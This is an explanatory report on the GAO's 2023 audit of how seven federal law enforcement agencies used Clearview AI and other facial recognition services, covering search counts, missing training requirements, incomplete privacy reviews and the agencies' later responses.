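# The GAO's 2023 audit of federal agents' use of Clearview AI and other facial recognition services

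## What the GAO examined and how it counted the searches

In September 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that seven federal law enforcement agencies had begun using outside facial recognition services without requiring staff training in the technology. Six of the agencies had run about 60,000 searches without a training requirement, most of them on Clearview AI, whose service searches billions of face images the company has gathered from public websites. The seventh had no record of how many searches it had run. The figures come from GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), an audit that ran from January 2022 to September 2023.

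The GAO audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. It can ask for records, interview officials and publish recommendations, but cannot make an agency follow them. Seven Democrats requested this audit: Senators Richard Durbin (then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee), Cory Booker, Christopher Coons, Edward Markey and Ron Wyden, and Representatives Jerrold Nadler and Jamie Raskin, the senior minority members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees. They wanted to know how federal law enforcement used facial recognition and how that use affected privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

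Nadler, Booker, Coons and Markey were also among the members of Congress who requested an earlier, broader survey, according to Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021). For that survey, published as *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO sent questionnaires to 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 had used systems belonging to someone outside the federal government, such as a state or a company. Thirteen of the 14 lacked complete, up-to-date information on which of these systems their staff were using. The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was then setting up a way to track them.

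Officials at one agency first told GAO that their employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches. Field staff at another agency had to reconstruct their past use from memory. Ten agencies told GAO that they had used Clearview AI, but that list was probably incomplete. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* pointed to five more whose employees appeared as users in the company's internal data. GAO made 26 recommendations to the 13 agencies, asking them to track the outside systems in use and assess their risks. By July 2023 the agencies had carried out 11 of the recommendations, some only in part.

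When GAO returned to the subject in 2022, it tried to count searches at agencies that had mostly not known which facial recognition services their staff were using. This time it sought data from the companies as well as the agencies.

### From probe photo to lead

The searches at issue are identification searches, which compare one face with many, unlike the check that unlocks a phone, which compares one face with one other. An investigator starts with a probe photo, which shows an unknown person and might be a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. It then calculates how similar that template is to the templates of the photos in a gallery, the service's stored collection. The investigator gets back possible matches from the gallery. Clearview AI includes links to the web pages where the company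 found the photos.

At this point, the investigator has a set of faces that resemble the one in the probe photo. If the person in that photo is not in the gallery, every face returned belongs to someone else. Errors are more likely when the probe photo is blurred or part of the face is hidden. The algorithms also differ in quality. GAO cited tests of 189 of them by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, which found in 2019 that accuracy often varied widely with race, ethnicity or country of origin, and with age and gender. Clearview AI told GAO that police should use its results only as investigative leads.

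In one arson case, investigators used facial recognition to find a lead, then checked it against phone records. Officials at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told GAO that a task force had video of a person suspected of setting fire to a Pennsylvania State Police vehicle in Philadelphia. Investigators uploaded images from the video to a facial recognition service. One possible match led them to a public social media profile, which indicated that its owner was in Philadelphia that day and listed a cell phone number. They then obtained a search warrant for the phone's location data, which placed the suspect at the scene at the time of the crime. The suspect later confessed.

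GAO chose neither this case nor any other at random, and it did not measure how often the services returned the right person.

### Four services, seven agencies

GAO used "facial recognition service" to mean a tool that a company or nonprofit offers, rather than a system that a government owns. The seven agencies reported using four such services.

Clearview AI is the general-purpose service, while the other three serve narrower purposes. By the time of the audit, Clearview's gallery held more than 30 billion images from sources including news, mugshot and social media sites. The company had put the number at roughly 3 billion in 2021. Spotlight, from the nonprofit Thorn, searches pictures from online sex advertising to locate exploited children and identify their traffickers. Traffic Jam, from Marinus Analytics, also draws on online sex advertising to identify victims of human trafficking.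 IntelCenter's service searches about 2.4 million faces extracted from publicly available terrorist material. These descriptions are based on what the providers told GAO or published.

| Agency | Department | Clearview AI | Thorn (Spotlight) | Marinus Analytics (Traffic Jam) | IntelCenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATF | Justice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Justice | Yes | No | No | No |
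| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Justice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US Marshals Service | Justice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of ICE | Homeland Security | Yes | No | No | No |
| US Secret Service | Homeland Security | Yes | No | No | No |
| US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Homeland Security | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*Services that each agency reported using to support criminal investigations, October 2019 to March 2022.*

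The "No" for CBP under Clearview AI means only that CBP did not report using it for the purposes and period of this audit. Accounts of the findings that credit all seven agencies with Clearview searches are therefore wrong, but CBP agents had used the service. The June 2021 survey listed CBP among the agencies that used Clearview AI between April 2018 and March 2020. In August 2021, GAO published another survey with the same main title, *Facial Recognition Technology*. In it, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that CBP agents had had temporary access since June 2019 through the New York State Intelligence Center. GAO does not reconcile these answers with the 2023 table. They may differ because the 2023 audit covered only support for criminal investigations, while CBP said that it used such services mainly for immigration enforcement and border security. CBP may also have left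 access through a state body out of its own account of what it used.

### Scope and yardsticks

GAO limited its selection to DHS and the Department of Justice (DOJ) because the two employ more than 80 percent of federal law enforcement officers. From the agencies within them that had reported owning or using facial recognition in 2020, it chose the seven with the most systems. GAO warned that this sample of heavy users does not represent federal law enforcement as a whole. The selection also relied on the agencies' own answers to the earlier survey, with the weaknesses already described.

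GAO counted searches made between October 2019 and March 2022, a period chosen to overlap with its earlier survey and include the latest data then available. Its findings on training rules, privacy paperwork and civil liberties policies describe the agencies as of April 2023. By then, three of the seven agencies had stopped using the services, though their earlier searches are still in the count.

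The audit excludes government-owned systems, including the FBI's own photo system, which has more than 40 million photos, and the state driver's license collections in which some FBI staff can request searches. It also excludes any company's service that an agency stopped using before October 2019 or started using after March 2022. The count therefore covers only a small part of federal face searches.

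Because agencies offered staff different courses on different terms, GAO counted an agency as requiring training only if it had issued a "written instruction to staff mandating training as a condition of access" to a service. General privacy training did not qualify, nor did voluntary or recommended courses. GAO therefore counted the FBI as having no requirement, although 10 of the 196 people there who had accessed Clearview AI had completed facial recognition training.

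No federal law or regulation required such training. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which includes representatives of both departments, had written training standards, but agencies did not have to follow them. GAO instead measured the agencies against their own policies, GAO's guidance on developing a workforce, and the government's general standards for internal control, which call for managers to identify risks and put controls in place. Because there were no binding national standards, GAO did not assess whether the existing courses were adequate. HSI's two courses took about four and a half hours in total, and the FBI's recommended course took 24 hours.

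Privacy was different, because here the departments did have rules. Both treat a photo of a face as personally identifiable information, and their guidance, some of which implements the E-Government Act of 2002, sets out what an agency must do before handing such information to an outside service. GAO tested four requirements:

- An initial privacy review, which an agency must complete when it intends to develop or buy a tool that will handle personal information. The review identifies possible problems and determines which further requirements apply.
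- A privacy impact assessment, a fuller analysis of how the tool handles personal information, what the risks are and how the agency can reduce them. An agency must finish it before acquiring the tool, if the initial review finds that the tool needs one.
- An assessment of privacy needs before acquisition. At DHS this means a checklist for every purchase, whatever its price; DOJ guidance tells staff to consider privacy from the beginning of a project.
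- Oversight of contractors who can see personal information. Contracts must contain privacy terms, such as nondisclosure agreements for the contractor's staff, and the agency must see that the contractor carries them out.

GAO gave full credit only for work that was both on time and accurate. It counted a review as partial if the agency finished it after staff had started searching, or if the review misdescribed what happened to uploaded photos. Where an agency had skipped the initial review, GAO could not tell whether the other three requirements applied and recorded them as undetermined. A row of undetermined results therefore usually means that the agency never did the initial review, so it does not indicate a lesser failing than a row of partial results.

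### Counting the searches

GAO defined a search as any comparison of a probe photo with a service's gallery, so an agent who ran the same photo on three different days made three searches. The counts below are therefore not numbers of people or cases.

| Agency | Clearview AI | Thorn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 15,567 | about 18,900 | about 34,500 |
| HSI | 16,678 | – | 16,678 |
| DEA | 5,250 | – | 5,250 |
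| Marshals Service | 4,093 | – | 4,093 |
| Secret Service | 1,886 | – | 1,886 |
| ATF | 549 | – | 549 |
| CBP | – | – | no data |
| All with data | about 44,000 | about 18,900 | about 62,900 |

*Searches from October 2019 to March 2022. The FBI's total and the bottom row are the author's own sums from GAO's figures.*

GAO rounds the total to 63,000 searches and gives the average as 69 a day. By the author's calculation, 62,923 searches over the 913 days from 1 October 2019 to 31 March 2022 average 68.9 a day, consistent with GAO's figure. The author also calculates that the FBI ran 55 percent of the counted searches and that Clearview AI handled 70 percent.

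The total is a minimum, and GAO considered the data reliable only for reporting a minimum. Thorn recorded only the last time an agency searched a given photo, so if an FBI agent ran one photo on Spotlight ten times, it counted as one search. Neither Marinus Analytics nor the FBI counted face searches on Traffic Jam, so the FBI's figure excludes them. The total includes no CBP searches because neither CBP nor its two providers, Marinus Analytics and IntelCenter, had tracked them. Marinus Analytics told GAO that it could build a counter if a client requested one. The total may also omit searches on systems that headquarters did not know about, a problem GAO had found in 2021.

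All the known gaps in the providers' records are at the three specialised services, so Clearview AI's share of the true number of searches was probably below 70 percent, by an unknown amount.

GAO's total of about 63,000 searches falls to the better-known "about 60,000" when searches made under a training requirement are excluded. GAO does not print this subtraction, but its figures support it. HSI was the only one of the seven agencies with a training requirement in force at any time in the search window. It began enforcing the requirement in March 2021, and its staff ran 2,689 Clearview AI searches from 4 March 2021 to the end of March 2022. Subtracting those from 62,923 leaves 60,234, including 13,989 that HSI ran before the requirement. HSI's average fell from about 27 searches a day in the 17 months before the requirement to about 7 a day in the 13 months after it, a drop GAO does not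 discuss. The requirement may have reduced the number of casual users, but ICE introduced other controls on these services around the same time, so the cause of the drop cannot be determined from these figures.

The 60,000 searches were made while an agency had no training requirement, though some may have been run by staff who had taken a course voluntarily. The total excludes searches that some HSI staff ran without the training that HSI by then required. GAO did not track the results of the searches, so it has no figure for how many produced a useful lead, pointed to the wrong person or preceded an arrest. It also did not set out to examine whether a bad match had harmed anyone. GAO based its case for training on risk, arguing that staff who do not know that a poor photo can produce a false match are more likely to submit such a photo and believe the result.

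## The FBI: training reported as required but only recommended

As of April 2023, the FBI did not require anyone to take training before using Clearview AI, Thorn or Marinus Analytics. Its officials had nevertheless told two internal review bodies that training was mandatory for one group of Clearview AI users, and both bodies had given their approval. The FBI ran more than half of the searches that GAO could count. It had a 24-hour course in comparing faces, far longer than any training the other agencies required, and its officials agreed that users would benefit from training.

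### Use first, review later

FBI staff began running face searches on Thorn's and Marinus Analytics' services in 2018, when both providers added the feature, and began sending photos to Clearview AI in August 2019. In June 2020, the FBI responded to American Oversight's request for records about Clearview by refusing to confirm or deny that it had any, according to the group's page *FOIA Number* (2020). A contract between the FBI and Clearview was public by January 2022, when Biometric Update published *Clearview AI's US law enforcement facial recognition footprint grows with FBI contract* (2022).

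One month later, in February 2022, program officials sent the FBI's AI Ethics Council documents about one operational unit's use of Clearview AI. The Council checks the bureau's AI systems against ethical principles that a 2020 executive order set for federal agencies. Its intake questionnaire states that staff must be trained to understand how to use an AI system and what its limits are. The officials answered that the unit's staff took the FBI's Face Comparison and Identification Training and training from Clearview AI itself. The documents described training as required to use the service. The Council found the unit's use ethical, partly for this reason.

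Program officials made the same claim in the initial privacy review for Clearview AI, which they completed in June 2022. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Unit, a part of the FBI's Office of the General Counsel that advises on privacy law, approved the review.

The FBI, however, had told staff in the operational unit that the course was a best practice. FBI officials confirmed to GAO that no employee had to take training to use any facial recognition service. The reviewers had therefore received wrong information about the rule. They had also received wrong information about what staff actually did, since few people in the unit had taken the course. GAO does not explain how the error arose or allege that anyone intended to mislead.

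The error mattered because reviewers treat training as a safeguard. In GAO's example of a privacy assessment, an agency identifies improper searches by staff as a risk and mandatory training as the remedy. A reviewer who believes the training is mandatory will judge the remaining risk to be smaller. Reviewers also had little means of catching the mistake themselves. Privacy officials at the audited agencies told GAO that they relied on program officials to learn the extent to which a service handled personal information.

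No one can know whether the Council would have reached a different conclusion with the correct facts. The documents also covered only one unit, while GAO found Clearview AI users in several. As of April 2023, fourteen months after the Council received the documents, FBI officials had still not clearly explained the training rule to either body.

### Ten trained users out of 196

GAO compared the FBI's records of staff who had completed facial recognition training by 30 September 2022 with Clearview AI's list of FBI staff who had accessed its service as of August 2022. Clearview AI's list had 196 names, and 10 of those people (about 5 percent) had completed the training, according to the FBI's records.

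The lists did not show whether people took the course before they began searching. GAO counted anyone whose name appeared on both lists as trained, so if the names matched correctly, at most ten people finished the course before their first search. GAO may also have missed some trained users. It matched people by first and last name alone, so a nickname or a changed surname could have prevented a match. It also worked from the FBI's own records, which may not have included training sessions that Clearview AI ran for its customers.

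The lists also did not show how much each person used the service. The ten trained users might have been specialists who ran a large part of the FBI's Clearview AI searches, or they might have run almost none. The 5 percent figure is a share of users, so it does not mean that untrained staff ran 95 percent of the searches. GAO could calculate the untrained share of searches directly for HSI because it had the date of every search and the name of the person who ran it.

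The FBI recommended the course only to staff in one unit. The 186 untrained users included people from that unit and from others, and GAO does not give separate numbers for the two groups, so the 5 percent figure does not show how many people ignored the FBI's advice. FBI officials said that more users had completed training after the comparison, but the audit contains no later count.

Despite these limits, the test is enough for the two reviews. It shows that recommending training had not produced a trained workforce, and that program officials' description to the Council was inaccurate even for the unit it covered.

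### The 2019 testimony

The FBI had already told the House Oversight Committee in June 2019 that trained FBI examiners review and evaluate "every face query", including results from the bureau's partners (Del Greco, 2019, *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco*). Del Greco was a deputy assistant director in the Criminal Justice Information Services Division, which runs the FBI's own photo system.

When GAO asked about this statement, FBI officials said the testimony concerned that division's use of facial recognition, which does not include Clearview AI. The text partly supports this. After its opening points, the testimony describes only two programs, both in the division. One is the photo system, which police forces can search. The other is a unit of specialists who search federal and state collections, such as passport and driver's license photos, for FBI agents. They compare the results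 by eye before sending an agent the most likely candidate. Staff also did not begin sending photos to Clearview AI until two months after the hearing.

But the sentence about "every face query" appears in a list of key points about the FBI's use of facial recognition, before any mention of a single division's programs, so a committee member could reasonably have taken it to cover the whole bureau. By then, FBI staff had been able to search faces on Thorn and Marinus Analytics since the previous year with no training requirement. The reply about Clearview AI does not address those two services.

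The testimony also shows that in December 2017 the FBI's director approved a requirement that police complete training before searching the bureau's photo system. The training had to follow guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose standards were voluntary for federal agencies. Del Greco reported 152,565 search requests to that system from law enforcement between fiscal year 2017 and April 2019. When FBI staff began using Clearview AI in August 2019, the bureau required less training of them than of local police searching its mugshots, and it continued to do so for more than four years.

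### The missing privacy reviews

By 2019 the FBI had published privacy impact assessments for both programs discussed in the testimony. At the time of the audit, it had none for the three outside services, and it had not completed the initial privacy review on time for any of them.

| Service | First FBI face searches | Initial privacy review | Privacy impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 2018 | Not complete by April 2023 | Need not yet determined |
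| Marinus Analytics | 2018 | November 2022; did not discuss face search | Needed, but not complete by August 2023 |
| Clearview AI | August 2019 | June 2022; wrongly described training as required | Sent to the Justice Department for approval in April 2023 |

*State of the FBI's privacy paperwork for each service, from GAO's audit.*

The Marinus Analytics review came about four years late and left out the service's facial recognition feature, the only one relevant to this audit, so it did not show that staff were uploading photos of faces. Thorn, a nonprofit, provides its service free, which may help to explain the gap in its case. The FBI never bought the service or signed a contract, and a purchase is one of the points at which an agency's rules call for a privacy check. The FBI had nonetheless determined that Thorn needed an initial review.

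Because these early steps were late or unfinished, GAO could not evaluate the FBI on the remaining two requirements.

### Whether the course would have reduced errors

GAO examined who at the FBI took the training but did not assess the courses, so its findings do not establish how much better a trained user would have done.

The 24-hour course, which the FBI last revised in December 2020, teaches staff to interpret facial recognition results. They learn to analyse features such as ears, eyes and mouths one by one, and to allow for changes such as ageing. The course rightly focuses on the point when staff decide whether any of the returned faces is worth pursuing. An agent who knows that two strangers can look alike in a blurred photo has at least a reason to reject a candidate who looks like a match.

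Teaching staff what to look for may not make their identifications more accurate. To measure the course's effect, the FBI would need to test staff before and after training on pairs of photos already known to show the same person or different people, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had not taken the course. Neither GAO's audit nor the 2019 testimony includes such a test.

Del Greco offered other evidence for the quality of the FBI's searches. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the algorithm that the FBI had chosen for its photo system ranked the right person first 99.12 percent of the time. Internal audits had found no misuse, and no agents had expressed concern about the specialist unit's accuracy. None of this shows how often the examiners who choose among the candidates make mistakes. The absence of complaints is especially weak evidence,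 since an agent who drops a false lead may never find out whether the software or the examiner was at fault. The algorithm's score also cannot be applied to Clearview AI, which searches a much larger and less orderly collection than the FBI's own system.

The case for requiring the course thus rested on a plausible account of how mistakes happen, and the audit gives no estimate of how many mistakes the training would have prevented. A requirement would have ended access for anyone unwilling to take the 24-hour course, whatever the quality of the teaching.

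### Recommendations 2 and 3

GAO addressed two of its ten recommendations to the FBI. It asked the director to clarify to the AI Ethics Council and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Unit the status of the training rule for Clearview AI users (Recommendation 2), and to require training for staff who use any facial recognition service in criminal investigations (Recommendation 3). The Justice Department agreed with both.

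The FBI finalised its Facial Recognition Technology Use Policy Directive in December 2023, three months after the audit appeared and in the same month as an interim policy for the whole Justice Department. The directive requires FBI staff who use facial recognition services to complete training that follows the Scientific Working Group's guidance. Training for police who search the FBI's photo system already had to follow that guidance. GAO closed recommendation 3 because of the directive.

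The directive also led GAO to close recommendation 2. FBI officials said in April 2024 that any part of the bureau named as a stakeholder in a draft policy must review it and comment. The directive names both the Council and the privacy unit, so, according to the officials, both had worked on it and knew the rule. This is a reasonable way to inform them of the rule from then on. GAO does not say whether the Council revisited its 2022 finding, which was based partly on a requirement that did not exist.

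When GAO closed the two recommendations, it did not update its earlier count of 10 trained users out of 196. The closures show that the FBI adopted a rule, but not that staff follow it. HSI's experience during the audit had shown that staff can get around such a rule.

### Clearview AI at the FBI in 2025 and 2026

The FBI remained interested in searching online images after the directive. In September 2024, it asked companies what they could offer, including how they had performed in any federal accuracy tests and how they handled disclosure and consent, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks options for facial recognition searches against online images*.

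The clearest public confirmation that the FBI still uses Clearview AI came in November 2025 from staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. PCLOB's *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025) lists Clearview AI as one of three commercial tools that carry a heightened risk to privacy. For counterterrorism work, FBI staff may use Clearview AI only when they have an open assessment or investigation. An assessment, the FBI's preliminary form of inquiry, needs only an authorised purpose and a clear objective. It doesn't require a particular factual basis or a supervisor's approval.

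PCLOB staff concluded that the FBI applies additional safeguards to Clearview AI. The public cannot check this because the FBI would not release the details, which went only to the White House, executive agencies and Congress. The public version of the staff's report lists conditions of access for the FBI's less sensitive tools, including privacy training and a supervisor's approval. It lists none for Clearview AI and includes no information on whether users have completed the face comparison training that the 2023 directive requires.

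In January 2026, GAO still listed as open its recommendation that the Justice Department complete the outstanding privacy work at its agencies, and the department had given no date for finishing. The entry does not break the work down by agency, so it is unclear whether the Clearview AI assessment that the FBI submitted in April 2023 was ever approved. According to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities* (June 2025), every AI deployment at the FBI goes through privacy impact assessments and the AI Ethics Council, but the FBI's history with the three services does not fit that description.

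The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses, published in early 2026, does little to fill the gap. It lists 50 uses at the FBI, up from 19 a year earlier. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* found three clearly labelled as facial recognition, all with deployment dates in 2025, although the FBI had used the technology for years. Nine of the 50 uses count as "high-impact". Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* explains that agencies had to document minimum safeguards for such uses by early April 2026 or stop them. When the inventory came out, all nine were in operation, and the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of them. Eight use systems from vendors that the inventory does not name.

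## The other six agencies: late rules, uncounted use and free trials

The FBI offered a long training course but did not require staff to take it. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the criminal investigation branch of ICE, required training from March 2021, but some of its staff ran searches without it. The Marshals Service began requiring training nearly four years after its staff started using Clearview AI. CBP could not say how often its staff ran facial recognition searches. Headquarters at ATF, the DEA and the Secret Service did not know that staff were using Clearview AI.

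### HSI's training rule

HSI began using Clearview AI in June 2019. According to GAO's summary, HSI's training material describes a case in which investigators took an image of a suspect's face from child sexual abuse material. A task force uploaded the image to a facial recognition service, and one possible match led to a public social media profile. Investigators used this and other evidence to find and arrest the suspect, who pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 35 years. Prosecutors announced the sentence in September 2020, six months before HSI began enforcing any training requirement.

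A January 2021 memorandum required staff to complete training before getting access. HSI began enforcing the requirement that March, when ICE told staff about it. The first course takes about three and a half hours and covers ICE's rules for outside services, the limits of the technology and the faults in probe photos that cause errors. It also teaches staff that they may not collect a probe photo solely because of a person's race, religion, political views or participation in a lawful protest. In July 2021, HSI added a one-hour course on Clearview AI, which teaches staff how to submit a photo and record each search in a tracking sheet and the case file.

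GAO then checked whether staff had followed the rule. It used names and email addresses to match HSI's training records with Clearview AI's records of who had searched and on which dates.

| Training status | Staff | Searches | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed required training before searching | 91 | 2,120 | 79% |
| Searched before completing it | 15 | 569 | 21% |
| Total | 106 | 2,689 | 100% |

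*HSI staff who searched Clearview AI from 4 March 2021 to 31 March 2022, from GAO's audit.*

Eleven of the 15 completed the training later, and four had not done so by the end of March 2022. By the author's calculation, the 15 averaged 38 searches each, against 23 for their trained colleagues. At least some of them therefore used the service repeatedly, although one or two heavy users could account for the difference. The table sorts people rather than individual searches, so the 569 may include some that the eleven ran after completing the training. Elsewhere in the audit, GAO puts the number of searches run before training at "over 500".

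HSI officials said they knew of no one who had used Clearview AI without the training. The official in charge of accounts was supposed to see proof of training before giving anyone access. GAO does not explain how 15 people got past this check. Some may have kept accounts they had opened before the rule existed. In January 2023, officials said that HSI did not periodically review users' training and had not evaluated whether its approval process worked.

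HSI's searches fell from about 27 a day to about 7 after the rule took effect, by the author's arithmetic. This drop is also hard to interpret. GAO drew no causal conclusion from its data, and it gives the number of HSI users only for the later period, so we can't tell whether fewer people were searching or each person was searching less.

In its first recommendation, GAO asked ICE to set up a process for periodically checking that HSI users had completed their training. In an August 2023 letter printed in GAO's audit, DHS replied that HSI had reviewed every licensed user in May and found that all had completed training before receiving a licence. DHS did not explain in the letter how this fits with the 15 people in GAO's table. They may have left, lost access or received new licences after completing the training. DHS asked GAO to close the recommendation immediately, but one review did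 not meet GAO's request for periodic checks.

GAO closed the recommendation after HSI introduced its Clearview Account Validation and Verification Process in June 2024. Only trained staff may now create an account, and HSI must review the accounts every year. GAO's closing note describes the process but gives no results, so there is no later figure to compare with the 21 percent.

### The privacy terms missing from HSI's contract

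HSI completed more of the privacy paperwork than most of the other agencies, but some of it was late or wrong. It finished its privacy impact assessment in May 2020, eleven months after staff began using Clearview AI. The assessment identified a risk that staff would submit photos unrelated to a criminal case, and proposed training, record-keeping and supervisors' review of case files as remedies. HSI officials said many of these were already in place by then. But training did not become a condition of access until eight months later, and HSI did not enforce that rule until March 2021.

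The initial privacy review wrongly stated that Clearview AI would delete each uploaded photo as soon as the search was complete. The company kept the photos for audits, as an addendum to HSI's contract required.

Before HSI bought the service, the agency's Privacy Office read the draft contract and recommended additional terms. One would have defined all records and data under the contract as federal government records. Another would have required a privacy contact to help HSI complete its compliance documents. The contracting officer removed these and other privacy terms from the final version, noting that contracting officers had discretion to do so, and did not tell the privacy officials. GAO found that the officials therefore did not know which privacy controls applied.

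Some protections remained in the contract, but HSI did not enforce them. Clearview AI employees with access to sensitive information had to sign nondisclosure agreements and take privacy training. HSI's acquisition officials collected no signed agreements and did not check whether employees had taken the training, because they believed the company's staff could not see the uploaded photos. Clearview AI told GAO that a small number of its employees could see them, though only with a valid legal reason. HSI's own privacy checklist had also indicated that the contractor would have access.

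HSI had no signed commitments from the Clearview AI employees who could have misused photos, and its privacy officials were relying on terms that were no longer in the contract. None of this shows that anyone at the company did misuse a photo.

### The Marshals Service's three users

Marshals Service staff began using Clearview AI in May 2019. The agency recommended training from February 2021 and required it from February 2023, during the audit. Users must take Clearview AI's virtual session, which lasts about four hours, before their first search, and a refresher every year. The agency relies on the company to run example searches and teach staff how to interpret the results, including the degree of confidence that the software assigns to a possible match. The agency separately requires general privacy training.

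The Marshals Service also had Clearview AI suspend the accounts of staff who no longer used or needed them, which cut the number of active accounts from 103 to three. The three remaining users had completed the training by February 2023. Anyone else who wants to search for a face must ask one of the three, who runs the search and reviews the results.

This arrangement is much easier to supervise than HSI's, since a manager can check three training records in minutes. The three users also probably get more practice than each of the 103 account holders did. But GAO did not assess how well the agency enforced the new rule, because the rule took effect during the audit. The audit also has no search counts for the period after the change.

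The Marshals Service started drafting its initial privacy review in April 2021, almost two years after the first searches, and sent it to the Justice Department in February 2023. The review was still incomplete in April 2023. GAO asked the Justice Department to complete the outstanding privacy work across its agencies, and made no recommendation to the Marshals Service itself.

### CBP's missing numbers

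CBP staff had access to IntelCenter's terrorism database from March 2018 and to Marinus Analytics' Traffic Jam from September 2020. CBP did not require facial recognition training for either. Officials told GAO this was partly because they believed staff rarely used the face search features. They said staff mostly used IntelCenter for news alerts and Traffic Jam for its collection of online advertisements.

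This may well have been true, since both services do more than search for faces, but CBP had no data to support it. The agency had no search counts and did not know how many staff had used the face search features, although both companies told GAO they could build a way to monitor this. Officials acknowledged that staff had run some searches to help other agencies' criminal investigations, including some on IntelCenter for a joint federal task force.

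CBP pointed to other training that might have helped. All staff took courses on protecting personal information and managing records. Some might have learned to compare faces while training to spot fraudulent documents, and a three-hour course in photo comparison was available. CBP had not assessed whether these courses gave users the skills they needed, which would have been hard to do because it had no list of users.

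CBP was the only one of the seven agencies to finish both an initial privacy review and a privacy impact assessment before using a service. It did so for IntelCenter, but neither document discussed face search. The assessment stated that CBP would send no information to IntelCenter, although a user has to upload a photo to search for a face. For Traffic Jam, CBP completed the initial review four months after staff started using the service. It decided it needed a full assessment but had not completed one by April 2023. Officials also failed to enforce the nondisclosure and training terms in the Marinus Analytics contract because they had not at first regarded the photos as personal information.

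GAO asked CBP to determine how many staff used face search to support other agencies' criminal investigations, and how often (Recommendation 4), and then to assess whether those staff would benefit from training (Recommendation 5). GAO added the wording about other agencies' investigations after DHS pointed out that the draft did not specify it. Both recommendations therefore exclude searches for immigration enforcement and border security, CBP's main uses of such services.

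In its August 2023 reply, printed in GAO's audit, DHS promised that CBP would work with current and future providers to get accurate figures, including the number of searches by each user, and would create training by the end of the year. CBP instead let both services expire at the end of September 2023, within weeks of the audit's publication. Its Office of Field Operations, which staffs the ports of entry, told all staff to stop using such services. It also built an online course on the department's rules and how to compare facial features. The course is compulsory for staff who plan to use any facial recognition service.

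GAO closed both recommendations as implemented. The course goes beyond Recommendation 5, which called only for an assessment. The case for closing Recommendation 4 is weaker. GAO's closing note gives no count of users or searches. The end of the two services removed the need to count future searches on them, but it did not show how much staff had used them over the previous five years.

### Clearview AI's free trials

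ATF, the DEA and the Secret Service had no contracts with Clearview AI. Their staff used free trial accounts, and officials at all three agencies told GAO that headquarters had not known. The counted searches on these accounts total 7,685.

| Agency | Period of use | Counted searches | Agency's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | April 2019 to April 2020 | 1,886 | Emailed staff a ban on Clearview AI searches in June 2020 |
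| DEA | August 2019 to August 2021 | 5,250 | Asked Clearview AI to close its accounts in August 2021 |
| ATF | July 2019 to May 2022, or March to May 2022 | 549 | Told staff in July 2022 that free trials were prohibited |

*Use of Clearview AI through free trials, from GAO's audit. The counts cover only October 2019 to March 2022.*

The DEA's trials were the most widespread, with staff in at least 37 field offices using them over two years. The DEA closed the accounts two months after GAO's June 2021 survey showed that most agencies did not know which facial recognition systems their staff were using.

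GAO gives two different periods for ATF's use and does not reconcile them. A timeline in the audit shows use from July 2019 to May 2022, while an appendix lists one field division's free trial between March and May 2022. The search count stops at the end of March 2022, so if the appendix gives the full period of use, ATF staff ran all 549 searches in a single month, or about 18 a day. That is more than twice the DEA's average across dozens of offices. A new trial could produce that many searches, but the longer period fits the count more easily.

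As with the FBI's free use of Thorn, there was no purchase to prompt a privacy check. None of the three agencies completed an initial privacy review or required training.

In its June 2020 email, the Secret Service gave possible government ethics concerns as the reason for its ban. It also reminded staff to send personal information to an internet service only under an agreement that protected the information's confidentiality and security. The DEA told the relevant staff that its investigators were not authorised to use facial recognition.

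By April 2023, all three agencies said they had stopped using the services, and GAO did not examine whether they needed training rules. The agencies could still have used results from searches run by others. ATF officials noted that the agency routinely works with state and local police, who may use such services in a joint investigation. Those searches would not appear in ATF's count.

### ICE's larger contract

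HSI officials told GAO that, within ICE, only HSI had used Clearview AI to support criminal investigations, and that ICE had not used it for immigration enforcement or deportations. They were describing the situation in 2023, and ICE has since spent much more on the service.

ICE's agreements with Clearview AI began in 2020 with a $224,000 contract to identify suspects in child exploitation cases, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. In September 2024 ICE placed a one-year order worth up to $1,102,500, according to the contract database HigherGov. On 5 September 2025 it signed an order worth up to $9,225,000 and immediately committed $3.75 million, more than three times the maximum value of the 2024 order.

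404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Face Recognition* quotes the procurement record, under which HSI is to use the software to identify victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and in cases of "assaults against law enforcement officers". Neither purpose is immigration enforcement, so the contract does not contradict what HSI told GAO. But the second could bring searches much closer to immigration enforcement. If someone hits an ICE officer during an immigration arrest, the assault is a criminal matter, and HSI could search for the person's face without describing the search as immigration enforcement.

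ICE's pre-award document was less specific. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects records of federal immigration policy, it described the software as supporting "a broad range of investigations including identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects". The procurement record better shows what ICE said it was buying, but the broader wording makes it harder to treat the two named purposes as firm limits. The number of searches HSI has run for each purpose since then is not public.

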